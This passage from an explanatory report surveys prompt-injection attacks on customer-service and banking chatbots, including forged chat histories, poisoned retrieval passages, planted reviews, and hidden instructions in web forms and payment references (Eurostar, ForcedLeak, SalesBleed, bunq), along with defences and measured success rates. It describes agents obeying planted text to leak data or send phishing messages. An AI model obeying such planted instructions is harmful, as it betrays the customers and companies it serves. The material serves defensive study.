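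The attacks were simple. Kaya and colleagues wrote five versions of each and kept the one that worked best on some of the models. They wanted to measure the effect of plugin design, and a more skilled attacker might do better. A shop with a refund tool also can't estimate its own risk from these figures, since the refund software may include checks that a Slack notification lacks.

### Keeping the history out of the visitor's hands

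This flaw has an ordinary fix, unlike prompt injection in general. To keep visitors from editing the history, the plugin can store the conversation on the server and accept only the new message from the browser. It can also leave storage to the model's provider, for example through OpenAI's Threads feature.

If the browser has to keep the history, the server can sign each message. It computes a short code from the message and a secret key that never leaves the server, then sends the code to the browser with the message. When the message comes back, the server computes the code again. If the visitor has changed a word or forged a message, the codes won't match, and the server can reject the request. The signature also has to cover the role and the message's place in a particular conversation. Otherwise, an attacker could relabel a genuine message or copy an approval from another customer's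 chat.

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most common plugin had moved the conversation history to its server by December. The maker of the second most common said that some customers' setups depended on changing messages, which made a fix "a delicate balance". Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The other six makers either did not respond or had not yet fixed the flaw when the study appeared. Kaya and colleagues counted about 5,700 websites with the seven unfixed plugins in April 2025, though many of those chatbots may not have worked.

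### The Eurostar chatbot

Large companies can make a similar mistake. In 2025 Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, examined the support chatbot of the cross-Channel train operator Eurostar. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his report at length.

Eurostar's chatbot also had the browser send the whole conversation with every message but, unlike the eight plugins, it had a safeguard against tampering. A filter checked each new message, and the server signed those that passed. When the browser sent the conversation back, however, the server verified only the latest message's signature. Donald could get a harmless message approved and hide his real instructions in an earlier message that the server never checked again. According to Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026), the latest message could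 even be empty. Donald used this method to obtain the chatbot's system prompt and the name of its model.

Donald then found that the chat window displayed the model's output as HTML without cleaning it first. By injecting instructions, he could make the chatbot return code of his choice, which his own browser ran. This would be more dangerous if he could plant the code in someone else's chat. He thought this might be possible because the server accepted made-up conversation and message numbers, but he didn't test it.

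*Eurostar chatbot analysis*, a commentary on the report, argues that only the HTML display was a real security bug and that the rest is general advice, such as not treating a prompt as a secret. This fairly describes the harm at the time, since the chatbot answered general questions and Donald reached no other customer's data. He conceded that the issues weren't very serious and was more worried about what would happen if Eurostar connected the bot to bookings or personal accounts.

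Eurostar and Pen Test Partners disagree mainly about how Eurostar handled the report. The firm wrote to Eurostar's address for security reports on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, and got no reply, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. After almost a month, it contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. The head of security told it to use the official reporting programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and had no record of the report. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* reports that when Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, asked for confirmation that Eurostar had received the report, the head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail. Pen Test Partners answered that blackmail requires a threat and that it had made none.

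Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data sat behind a login and was never at risk. Donald's findings are consistent with that. The company also said that it had "addressed promptly" any issues found in early testing. The unanswered messages make this claim harder to accept, though the date of the repair isn't public. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed everything.

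### How well newer models resist

The models in the plugin study date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since reported large improvements, mostly in system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that accompany new models.

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security firm, got past Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.7% of single attacks and 63% of the time when given 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. On a newer test, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.5% for single attacks and 5.5% after 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, the rates fell to 0.2% and 2.0%, TechFeed reports.

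The newer test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, in which the model writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, after Claude models had scored almost perfectly on the older one. The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 therefore don't exactly measure the progress between them.

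Results also vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in a different coding test, or 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.8 may well be safer than Opus 4.6 despite the higher rate in coding, since the attacker in its test adapted to the model's responses.

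The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injection succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a shop that reaches the model through a plugin may not get the same safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

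TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, as in the plugin study. This suggests that the customer's own messages are now the easier part of a support chatbot to defend.

Two outside groups, Gray Swan and the UK institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview themselves and found that 0.1% of single attacks succeeded, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's system card. This is better evidence than a developer's test of its own product. But Anthropic published the figures in its own card, and no outside group appears to have repeated the tests on a customer-service chatbot.

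The published tests also provide little evidence about forged histories. They mostly place hostile text in web pages, files and tool results, where a truthful label can help the model distrust it. Forged messages lack that label. The nearest published evidence concerns prefill, in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. Like a forged assistant message, prefill presents the model with text that falsely appears to be its own. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6, even though it improved on most other measures of alignment. General improvements in alignment therefore don't guarantee that a model will handle such text better.

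Small shops may also be slow to adopt newer models. Kaya and colleagues looked into 37 chatbots that were visible on a website but didn't answer, and found that two had stopped working because the provider had retired the model.

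## Instructions hidden in retrieved pages and documents

An attacker can hide an instruction in a review of the Harbour kettle and reach the kettle shop's model without opening the chat. The attack works only if the search picks the passage containing the instruction and the model then follows it.

### How the search picks passages

The search compares the embedding of Maya's question with the embedding of each passage in the knowledge base. These lists contain 768 numbers in one small model and 4,096 in a larger one, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The software scores each passage against the question, commonly by cosine similarity:

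$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

Here *q* is the question's embedding and *p* is the passage's. The software calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists.

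Suppose embeddings had just two numbers. If Maya's question were (4, 3) and the leaflet's advice about the lid seal were (3, 4), the top of the fraction would be 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom 5 × 5 = 25, for a score of 0.96. A passage about descaler with the embedding (3, −4) would score 0. The software sorts the passages by score and inserts the top few into the prompt, three in Maya's case.

A planted passage can reach the prompt even with a low score, provided it outscores enough of the honest passages. If the prompt has room for five passages, the planted one gets in as long as no more than four honest ones score higher. Overlapping passages also help the attacker. With 600-token passages that overlap by 300, as in the simulated water-bottle shop, almost everything on a page appears in two passages, so a single review has two chances to be retrieved.

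### Getting retrieved and getting followed

The chance that a planted instruction affects a given reply is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the search picks up the review for half the questions and the model follows it in a fifth of those cases, the attack affects a tenth of the replies.

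Many experiments on indirect injection have measured only whether the model follows hostile text once it has been retrieved. The researchers put the text straight into the prompt, or made sure the latest email was hostile and then had the user ask about it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues also measured whether hostile text is retrieved in the first place. They took 11 public collections used to test search engines, ranging from about 26,000 documents to 8.8 million. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one hostile text and checked whether it came up in the top five results.

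A bare instruction never reached the top five results in any of the collections. The researchers then used software to find a short string of words that, placed in front of the instruction, made it more similar to the question. With the string added, the instruction reached the top five almost every time on seven of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time on harder ones. Finding a string for one question cost about 21 US cents with OpenAI's embedding service.

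Competition from honest documents affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. On the largest collection, the fifth-best honest document scored 0.75 on average where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed. A shop with a dozen good pages about leaking kettles is therefore a somewhat harder target than a shop with only one paragraph about them.

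The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the shop uses. Strings prepared on one small open model got the text retrieved only 10% of the time when OpenAI's model did the search. Strings prepared on OpenAI's model got it retrieved 74% of the time on average when other models did the search. Guessing may not be hard when the shop uses a plugin, because OpenAI's storage service is one of the two that plugins most commonly rely on. Chang and colleagues tested only searches that rank by embeddings, and they acknowledge that adding keyword matching, or a second model that re-ranks the results, might weaken the attack.

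Their result for bare instructions is less reassuring for a shop than it sounds, because those instructions were unrelated to the questions, while a review on the Harbour's page is already about the Harbour. Splitting the page may also put the review in the same passage as the manufacturer's description, which the search is supposed to find. In their simulated shop, Kaya and colleagues only had to name the product in their hostile review to get it retrieved.

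Even text that the search always finds may not make the model follow its instructions. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a mailbox to search and tools for sending email. The search returned their specially prepared texts for nearly every question, but the model gave the attacker's fixed answer in only 2% to 16% of attempts. When the text contained an instruction to email a malicious link to all the user's contacts, the model did so more than 90% of the time. The researchers note that GPT-4o tended to resist openly harmful text but complete routine email tasks. For a support chatbot, routine tasks can include issuing refunds. Each percentage comes from only ten questions, repeated five times.

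The two factors also can't be tested entirely separately, because the words that help a text get retrieved may change how the model responds to it. GPT-4o-mini ran a malicious script in 4% of attempts when the researchers put only the instruction in its prompt, and in 26% when the text included the string that helped the search retrieve it. An operator who tests a chatbot by pasting hostile text into the prompt may therefore underestimate the risk.

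### Planted facts and useless answers

An attacker can also plant a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a fake review claiming that the shop refunds leaking kettles for two years. If the chatbot repeats this as fact, it misleads the customer. This isn't prompt injection by the definition used here, because the chatbot has arguably done what the shop asked by answering from the retrieved text.

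In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning a knowledge base and delivering instructions through retrieved text as separate kinds of attack, though some attacks combine them. They report that PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers, succeeded 97% of the time on a standard set of questions when it added five passages per question. Chang and colleagues succeeded 58% of the time on the same set, using a single planted passage and an older open model. The difference in models may explain some of that gap, but one false passage may also be less convincing when legitimate ones contradict it.

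Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text does not protect it against false statements in that text, because they contain no command to ignore.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, point out that someone who plants false facts usually has to know the question in advance. Their method avoids this by also altering the customer's question on its way to the model, which requires control of the plugin or a server in between. An attacker with that much access to the kettle shop would have easier options, and would hardly need to alter the question, since anyone can guess that customers will ask about returns and leaks.

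A planted document can also make answers useless without making them false. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested documents that surround a question with invented disagreement or uncertainty, which leads the model to hedge. The chatbot might politely tell Maya that accounts of the returns policy differ and that she may wish to consult several sources. In the main tests, the search ranked these documents in its top five for more than 94% of the questions. Over 79% of the replies became fluent but uninformative, while fewer than 15% became open refusals. A shop would notice refusals sooner than vague answers, which it might blame on a gap in its own pages.

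The models hedged even though they still had the material for a good answer. The researchers had supplied one extra passage so that the planted document wouldn't displace a genuine one, and they used only questions that the system had answered well before the attack. Increasing the number of passages from four to ten didn't solve the problem.

These results come mostly from Llama 2 and an early Mistral model, both now old, with limited tests on commercial models. GPT-4.1 mini graded the replies. In one variant, 74% of the replies became useless, although the planted document reached the top five for only 71% of the questions. The attack can only work when the document is retrieved, so either the document sometimes ranked sixth and took the extra place, or some replies went bad for another reason.

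### How many shops are exposed

Fifteen of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined had scrapers that copied third-party text from the researchers' test pages along with the site's own. To see whether this happens on live sites, they randomly selected 100 shops with working chatbots built with the most common plugin. Forty-one accepted reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 chatbots up to five questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots replied with specific details from the reviews.

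With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%. If 13% held for all of the roughly 1,100 shops in the researchers' data, about 140 would be exposed, though shops with other plugins may differ. The method probably missed some cases, because several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers but may still have had access to the reviews. It also covered only reviews and comments, while guest posts, support threads, community wikis and social media feeds can also bring strangers' text onto a company's website.

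If a chatbot repeats a complaint from a review, that shows only that reviews can reach its prompt. The researchers planted nothing on live sites for ethical reasons, so they don't know how many of the 13 chatbots would have followed an instruction.

### Why a planted review keeps working

An attack typed into the chat normally ends with the conversation, but a planted review stays in the knowledge base and can affect any customer whose question retrieves it, without further effort from the attacker. These customers have done nothing unusual, so limiting messages per visitor or checking for suspicious questions won't catch the attack.

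Many plugins scrape the website on a schedule to keep the chatbot up to date, so a new review can enter the knowledge base without anyone at the shop approving it for that use. If a plugin copies the visitor's open page into the prompt, the attacker's review doesn't have to be retrieved by a search, and the first factor in the formula is 1 if the review is visible on that page.

The shop owner would have a hard time tracing the problem. Thirteen of the 15 plugins record the customer's question and the chatbot's reply in their dashboards but not the retrieved passages. If the chatbot sent Maya to a fake repair service, the owner could see the reply but not which review had caused it, though with some plugins the model provider's logs would show the passage. Deleting the review from the website may not be enough, because the knowledge base can keep its copy until the next scrape.

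Kaya and colleagues reported this risk to the makers of the two most common plugins. Neither had addressed it when the study appeared, although the first plugin's maker had fixed the forged-history flaw.

### Where the plugin puts retrieved text

Only one of the 15 plugins put retrieved text under the tool role, where it belongs. Seven used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. The seven that used the system role accounted for nearly three-quarters of the websites in the April 2025 count. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had no logs and worked out the role by questioning the chatbot, so they may have got a few wrong.

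The researchers tested the effect of placement in their simulated water-bottle shop. A hostile review contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the customer the results. An innocent customer then asked about the product. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model ran that search and included the links in its reply. They tried five placements on 11 models, with ten runs for each combination.

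They also tested wrapping, which puts retrieved text between tags that mark it as data. The table gives the average number of successful attacks in ten runs under their "hardened" system prompt, which tells the model to refuse tasks outside its role.

| Where the retrieved text went | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the end of the system prompt | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
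| Assistant message | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Without tags, moving the text from the system prompt to a tool message reduced the average from 3.5 to 0.6, though some attacks still succeeded. Putting the text in a user message gave the worst result, probably because a model is supposed to do what its user asks.

Models differed sharply when the review sat at the end of the system prompt. Six of the 11 never followed it there, while the other five did so in three to nine runs out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each followed it nine times out of ten in that position but never under the tool role. Kaya and colleagues think that more capable models are better at following whatever appears in the system prompt, including text that doesn't belong there. A shop that upgrades its model but keeps a badly designed plugin could therefore become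 less safe.

Wrapping retrieved text in tags helped some models and harmed others. For OpenAI's models, tags reduced the average in all five placements, including from 0.6 to zero under the tool role. For Google's Gemini models, the average rose from 1.3 to 3.3 under the tool role and from 1.3 to 6.3 in assistant messages. The researchers recommend that all plugins wrap retrieved text. Their figures support that for OpenAI's models, but a shop that uses Gemini should test it first.

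The attack in this experiment was fairly weak. In a smaller follow-up, blunter instructions sometimes succeeded about four times as often. The improvements developers report for newer models provide little evidence about plugins that paste a stranger's review into the system prompt.

### A month at the kettle shop

Combining these rates with the two-factor formula shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose, for illustration, that customers ask 2,000 questions a month about the Harbour kettle and that the search retrieves the planted review for 90% of them. The review then enters 1,800 prompts a month.

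If the plugin adds retrieved text to the system prompt, the measured average of 3.5 in 10 gives 1,800 × 0.35 = 630 affected replies. If it puts the text in the tool role, the average of 0.6 in 10 gives 1,800 × 0.06 = 108. To get the same reduction by making the review harder to find, the shop would have to cut the retrieval rate from 90% to about 15%.

A real shop runs one model, however, and its result could be far from the average. With the review in the system prompt, the attack succeeded in nine of ten runs on Sonnet 4, a rate that would affect about 1,620 replies. With the review in the tool role, it succeeded in none of ten runs, but so few runs can't rule out a success rate that would affect dozens of replies a month. The harm per reply also varies. The experiment's review only advertised a competitor, while one that sent customers to a fake repair service could cost each of them money.

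### Keeping strangers' text out

Checking for unnatural-looking text isn't a reliable way to find planted passages. Zhang and colleagues tried a common test that flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. On general-knowledge questions, it did barely better than chance. On financial questions, the planted documents were more predictable than the genuine ones, so the test tended to flag the genuine ones instead.

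Knowing where a text came from is more useful. Researchers have paid little attention to controlling where texts come from, according to Xu and colleagues, who reviewed 135 studies published up to April 2026. In 42 of them, the attack began with material planted in the knowledge base, but only four focused on protecting or repairing the knowledge base. This count doesn't measure how well those four defences work. Few of the defences in the survey, of any kind, had been tested against an attacker who knew about them and adapted.

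The simplest control for a small shop is to choose the sources by hand. Plugins accept uploaded documents as well as scraped pages, so the kettle shop could turn the scraper off and give its chatbot the returns policy, the delivery terms and a product sheet for each kettle. Reviews could then no longer get in through the scraper. Somebody would have to update the documents whenever a policy changed, and an outdated policy can mislead customers as badly as a planted one. The shop would also still depend on its suppliers, because the advice about the Harbour's lid seal came from a manufacturer's leaflet, and any false or hostile sentence in that leaflet would reach the chatbot too.

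If the shop keeps scraping, it can attach a provenance label to each passage to record who wrote it. Including a label such as "customer review" in the prompt might stop the model from presenting a reviewer's claim as company policy. But the label is only text in the prompt, and the mixed results for tags are a reason not to rely on it. Labels are more dependable when ordinary software uses them. For example, the shop's search could exclude every passage by an outside author when a question concerns refunds, regardless of its content. The shop could also remove everything from a suspicious account in one step.

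To add provenance labels, a developer must know which parts of a page the shop wrote, but scrapers generally discard the formatting that would show this. Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster (for "user-generated content") to recover this information. It groups a page's text by its position in the HTML structure, then uses a language model to look for signs of user-written content, such as usernames, dates and question-and-answer threads. It lists the sections that probably contain such content, each with a confidence score, and the developer can exclude them from the knowledge base.

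The researchers checked the tool by hand on three pages from each of ten real shops. It found the right sections every time and wrongly flagged one other. Scanning cost about five cents per page, or around $10 for a shop with 200 pages. The test was small, though, and a tool that failed on one site in five would still have about an 11% chance of passing all ten.

UGCBuster also uses a language model to read the text it is meant to catch, so an attacker might write a review that it misclassifies as the shop's own text. The researchers didn't report testing this. The paper's peer reviewers noted that it was unclear how well UGCBuster would hold up against adaptive attackers.

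Excluding reviews deprives honest customers of information that product pages often leave out, such as whether a kettle is noisy or starts to leak after a month. Kaya and colleagues suggest that developers could check flagged sections by hand or include them with stricter formatting. In a shop with a few dozen products, a staff member could also read the reviews and write a short summary of the common complaints for the chatbot.

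## Instructions hidden in names, forms and payment references

Even if the kettle shop turned off its scraper, strangers could still get text into its chatbot's prompt, because the shop's own database stores what they write. Maya's name and delivery note reached the prompt this way.

A user-controlled field is a database field in which a customer or outsider can write text. A single row can contain both user-controlled fields and fields that the system fills in. In a shop's order record, the system enters the order number, price and delivery date, but the buyer writes any gift message. In a record of a bank transfer, the bank enters the date and amount, but the payer writes the description. A developer who decides table by table what to trust will therefore make mistakes.

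Users' control over menu fields and staff notes is less obvious. A customer who picks a kettle's colour from a menu controls the value in that field but can't put a sentence there, provided the server rejects anything that isn't on the menu. A note that an employee pasted from a customer's email is user-controlled, even if the database lists the employee as its author.

### Why developers trust these fields

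The application itself fetches the record from the shop's database, so the record looks like the shop's own data to the developer who connects the chatbot. The form that collected the text may be years old and built by someone else.

Instructions typed into these fields were harmless as long as only people and ordinary code read them. A courier who found a delivery note telling him to refund the customer would ignore it and deliver the parcel, and the label printer would just print it. The main programs that might act on such text were databases and web browsers. Programmers learned to protect databases with parameterised queries, and browsers by encoding the characters they would interpret as code. Neither protection alters a plain English sentence, which is all an attacker needs to influence a language model.

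### Who wrote the text and who is using the assistant

How much harm the text can do depends on whose session the model reads it in.

| Who wrote the text | Who is using the assistant | Whose authority the text borrows | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | The same customer | The shop's, because the text looks like part of its records | The shop |
| An outsider | A customer | The customer's, because the session has access to her account | That customer |
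| A customer or outsider | An employee | The employee's, which often covers every customer's records | The company and its other customers |

A customer who writes an instruction into his own name field gains little over typing it into the chat, since either way he affects only his own conversation. The field can still help him if the shop's software copies his record into the system prompt, which labels his words as the shop's. In the plugin study, OpenAI's models were much more likely to obey hostile text with that label.

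The victim of an instruction hidden in a gift message is someone other than its writer. When a customer asks where her parcel is, the model reads the message in a session with access to her orders and the ability to change her delivery address. She also has good reason to believe the reply, because it appears on the shop's own website.

The same text can belong in different rows of the table at different times. Maya's delivery note belongs in the first row while she is chatting about her kettle. If an employee later asks a staff assistant to summarise the week's deliveries, the note belongs in the third row, and an instruction in it could cause the assistant to access records that Maya has no right to see.

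An attacker who targets a staff assistant faces an extra difficulty because the employee, not the attacker, sees the reply. To steal data, the attacker must find a way to get it out of the company.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce, which makes customer-record software, offers Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer data. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature stores enquiries from a public web form as "leads", or potential customers. In July 2025, researchers at Noma Labs, part of a security firm, found that anyone able to fill in this form could get Agentforce to leak customer data. Their report, *ForcedLeak* (2025), rates the flaw 9.4 on a ten-point severity scale. The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on, according to The Hacker News (2025).

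The researchers first asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered correctly, so they knew it would handle requests unrelated to sales. They then compared the form's fields. The first name and company fields accept 40 characters and the last name and email fields accept 80, which the researchers considered too few for their purpose. The description field accepts 42,000, or roughly 7,000 English words.

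They wrote four numbered requests in the description. The first two were fairly harmless, and one of them repeated the question about colours. The third asked for the email addresses of the company's leads. The fourth asked for an image at the end of the reply, with those email addresses in the image's web address.

The text did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then looked up the email addresses and added the image to its reply. To display the image, the employee's browser requested it, without needing a click, from a server the researchers controlled, and the request contained the stolen addresses.

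Noma describes the employee's question as a standard business request, but its wording helped the attack. The employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results, which gave the agent some reason to follow the instructions in the description. The researchers call this their optimised version and don't report whether a simple request for a summary would also have worked.

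Salesforce's pages guarded against this kind of leak by giving the browser a list of domains from which it could load images. A stranger's server would not normally be on the list. However, one of the listed domains, with a name that looked like Salesforce's own, had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5.

Noma writes that the data could not have left without this domain. That may be too strong, because the list also allowed any address under Amazon's cloud-hosting domain, where anyone can rent space. PromptArmor, another security firm, advises Salesforce's clients to avoid such broad entries in their own lists.

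### Salesforce's fix and its limits

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. On 8 September, it began to enforce Trusted URLs, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. This control blocks links in Agentforce's output unless an administrator has approved the domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that Salesforce announced it as a protection against malicious links and data theft through prompt injection. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

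Salesforce does not mention ForcedLeak in its *Security Advisories*, but it announced a related change there in August 2025. Agentforce's standard actions would require confirmation before they updated a customer's contact details, cancelled an order or reset a password, among other things. This protects an honest customer from text that someone else planted, because she can refuse a cancellation she didn't request, but it doesn't help against a customer who planted the text himself, since he will confirm the action. It probably wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak either, because that attack needed only a lookup and an image.

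These changes limited what an agent could do after reading a hostile description, but outsiders could still get an agent to read one. In April 2026 the firm Capsule Security used public forms to steer Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

On 24 September 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs published another attack through the Web-to-Lead form, called SalesBleed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that it extracted company names and deal sizes and bypassed the Trusted URLs control. It bypassed the control through DNS, the system that computers use to find the server behind a domain name. An attacker can put stolen data into a domain name, so that looking up the name reveals the data. Zenity had reported the problem in June,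 and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

Zenity considers any agent vulnerable if it reads records from outsiders, can display links or images, and has access to sensitive data. Willison had already identified the same combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", in ForcedLeak. Salesforce has twice blocked the method used to get data out, but neither fix stops outsiders from writing to the agent. A researcher who finds another method can therefore use the same form.

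### A two-cent transfer at bunq

Bank customers can't control what other people write in the descriptions of payments they receive. This makes the payment description a convenient way to attack a customer, and two security firms showed how in 2026.

The first case involved bunq, an online bank based in Amsterdam. Its assistant, Finn, also handles customer support and has answered millions of questions since its launch in 2023, according to bunq (2025). Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security firm Blue41, describe the attack in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They don't name the assistant, but it was presumably Finn.

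A €0.02 transfer to a customer's account contained an instruction for the bank's assistant in its description. When the customer later asked for recent transactions, the bank's software fetched the descriptions along with the amounts. The assistant then produced a phishing message that looked like an identity check from the bank. Such a message can mention the customer's real payments, because the assistant has access to them. The bank's existing filters missed the instruction because it resembled ordinary transaction data.

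Transfers to 10,000 customers would cost €200 at two cents each. But the attacker would also need the customers' account numbers, and each transfer would leave a record of the account it came from. A phishing email is cheaper and harder to trace, though fewer people would probably believe it. Vissers and Van hamme didn't measure how many customers the attack would have deceived.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Blue41, which sells software that monitors AI assistants and so has a commercial interest in its conclusion that filters aren't enough. Blue41 says it "helped" bunq but doesn't say whether bunq hired it. The bank doesn't appear to have published its own account, and Blue41 calls it only "a leading European bank" in a later version of the article. Blue41 reports that it and the bank confirmed together that the fix worked. It lists several remedies the two discussed,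 such as restricting links and passing fewer description fields to the assistant, but doesn't say which ones the bank adopted.

### A second bank and a stricter field

The second case is better documented, though the bank is not named. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a researcher's test of the chatbot at the firm's own business bank. He asked it to add a payee whose name contained web code. The chatbot repeated the name in its reply, and his browser ran the code. By itself this was a minor flaw, because he had attacked only his own session.

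He then tried to deliver the code through payment references, which anyone who sends money can write. European rules for bank transfers limit a reference to 140 characters and forbid the angle brackets that web code normally needs. These limits would very probably have stopped him on an ordinary banking website. But a language model can decode text, so he encoded the forbidden characters, split the code between two one-cent transfers, and included an instruction to reassemble it.

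When the customer asked for the month's transactions, the code ran in the customer's logged-in session. The demonstration retrieved only the account holder's email address, but malicious code could have done much more. The researcher thought the bank's additional login checks were the only obstacle to emptying the account.

The demonstration doesn't prove that the two payment references would have been enough by themselves, because the customer's question repeated some of the instructions. The researcher explains that he was using a live banking system and his company's real account, and didn't want to send too many suspicious transfers.

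The bank first classified the flaw as affecting only the person who typed in the code. That was true of the payee's name, which the customer writes, but not of a payment reference, which someone else can write. After Positive Security explained the difference, the bank fixed the problem on 15 July 2026, two days after the original report. It now encodes web code in the chatbot's replies so that browsers display the code instead of running it. This standard fix removes the worst consequence, but a planted reference could presumably still change what the chatbot tells a customer.

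One of the test conversations was also forwarded automatically to a human support agent. If the agent's software displayed the code the same way, the attack could have reached the bank's staff. The researcher didn't test this.

### Whether criminals have used such fields

Researchers demonstrated ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and the attacks on bunq and the second bank, and there is no public report that criminals used any of these flaws. Despite its title, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the vulnerabilities that Capsule found and mentions no actual theft.

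Positive Security mentions a real case in which hackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Judging from its brief description, they simply asked the chatbot to send password reset links to an email address of their choice, so they had no need to hide instructions in a database.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. An employee may not notice an extra image in a reply, and months can pass before anyone asks about a planted enquiry. But the text stays in the record, so a company can look for it afterwards. Noma advised Salesforce's clients to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions.

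These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but none provides a success rate, so a shop can't use them to estimate how often an attack would work.

### Protecting the name and the delivery note

The simplest protection, which works with any model and any wording of the attack, is to leave a field out of the prompt. Vissers and Van hamme advise banks to give the assistant only the fields it needs for the customer's request. To answer Maya's question about a leaking kettle, the assistant needs neither her name nor her delivery note. The lookup tool could return only the order number, product, price and delivery date, so that nothing she had written in other fields would affect the reply.

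If the shop still wants its chatbot to greet Maya by name, the model can write a placeholder, and ordinary code can replace it with "Maya" after the model has finished. Salesforce has a related feature for keeping personal data away from the model, which, according to PromptArmor, replaces sensitive data with a placeholder before sending the prompt. To protect against injection, the shop should replace the entire name field, whatever it contains, because software that looks for names might miss an instruction typed into the field.

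This protection depends on two details. The code that inserts the name has to encode it for the browser, or the shop will repeat the second bank's mistake. The shop also has to save the reply with the placeholder, not the name. Otherwise the attacker's text would return to the prompt with the customer's next message, labelled as the chatbot's own words.

Length limits are less useful. Noma rejected the name fields as too short because it wanted to fit in four requests and a web address, but an instruction to approve every refund would need only about 41 characters, the length of Maya's delivery note. An attacker can also spread text over several fields. The four short fields on the Salesforce form hold 240 characters in total, and the researcher at the second bank used two payment references to get around the length limit. An 80-character limit on names is still worth having because it affects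 almost no honest customers and rules out the longest attacks.

Restricting which characters a name can contain has a similar weakness, since an instruction in plain English needs only letters and spaces. The shop could ban digits and most symbols, but it would have to allow the apostrophe in names like O'Neill. Banning spaces as well would stop most sentences, but it would also reject surnames that contain a space, such as Van hamme.

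The shop can replace the free-text delivery note with a menu, where Maya could choose "leave with a neighbour", and a digits-only field for the house number. The model would then receive the shop's own phrase followed by the number 14. The server must check both values, because an attacker can bypass the form and send any text.

Codes can't cover everything customers want to explain, such as a broken bell or a dog behind the gate. The shop could keep a free-text note for the courier and give the model only the codes. If Maya asked the chatbot what her note said, ordinary software could display it beneath the reply without passing it to the model.

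A bank could display transactions in the same way. The model would write an introductory sentence, and ordinary code would add the list of transactions and their descriptions below it. This would be enough for a customer who wants to see recent payments, but the model would have to read the descriptions if the customer asked which payments were for a holiday flat.

### Text the model has to read

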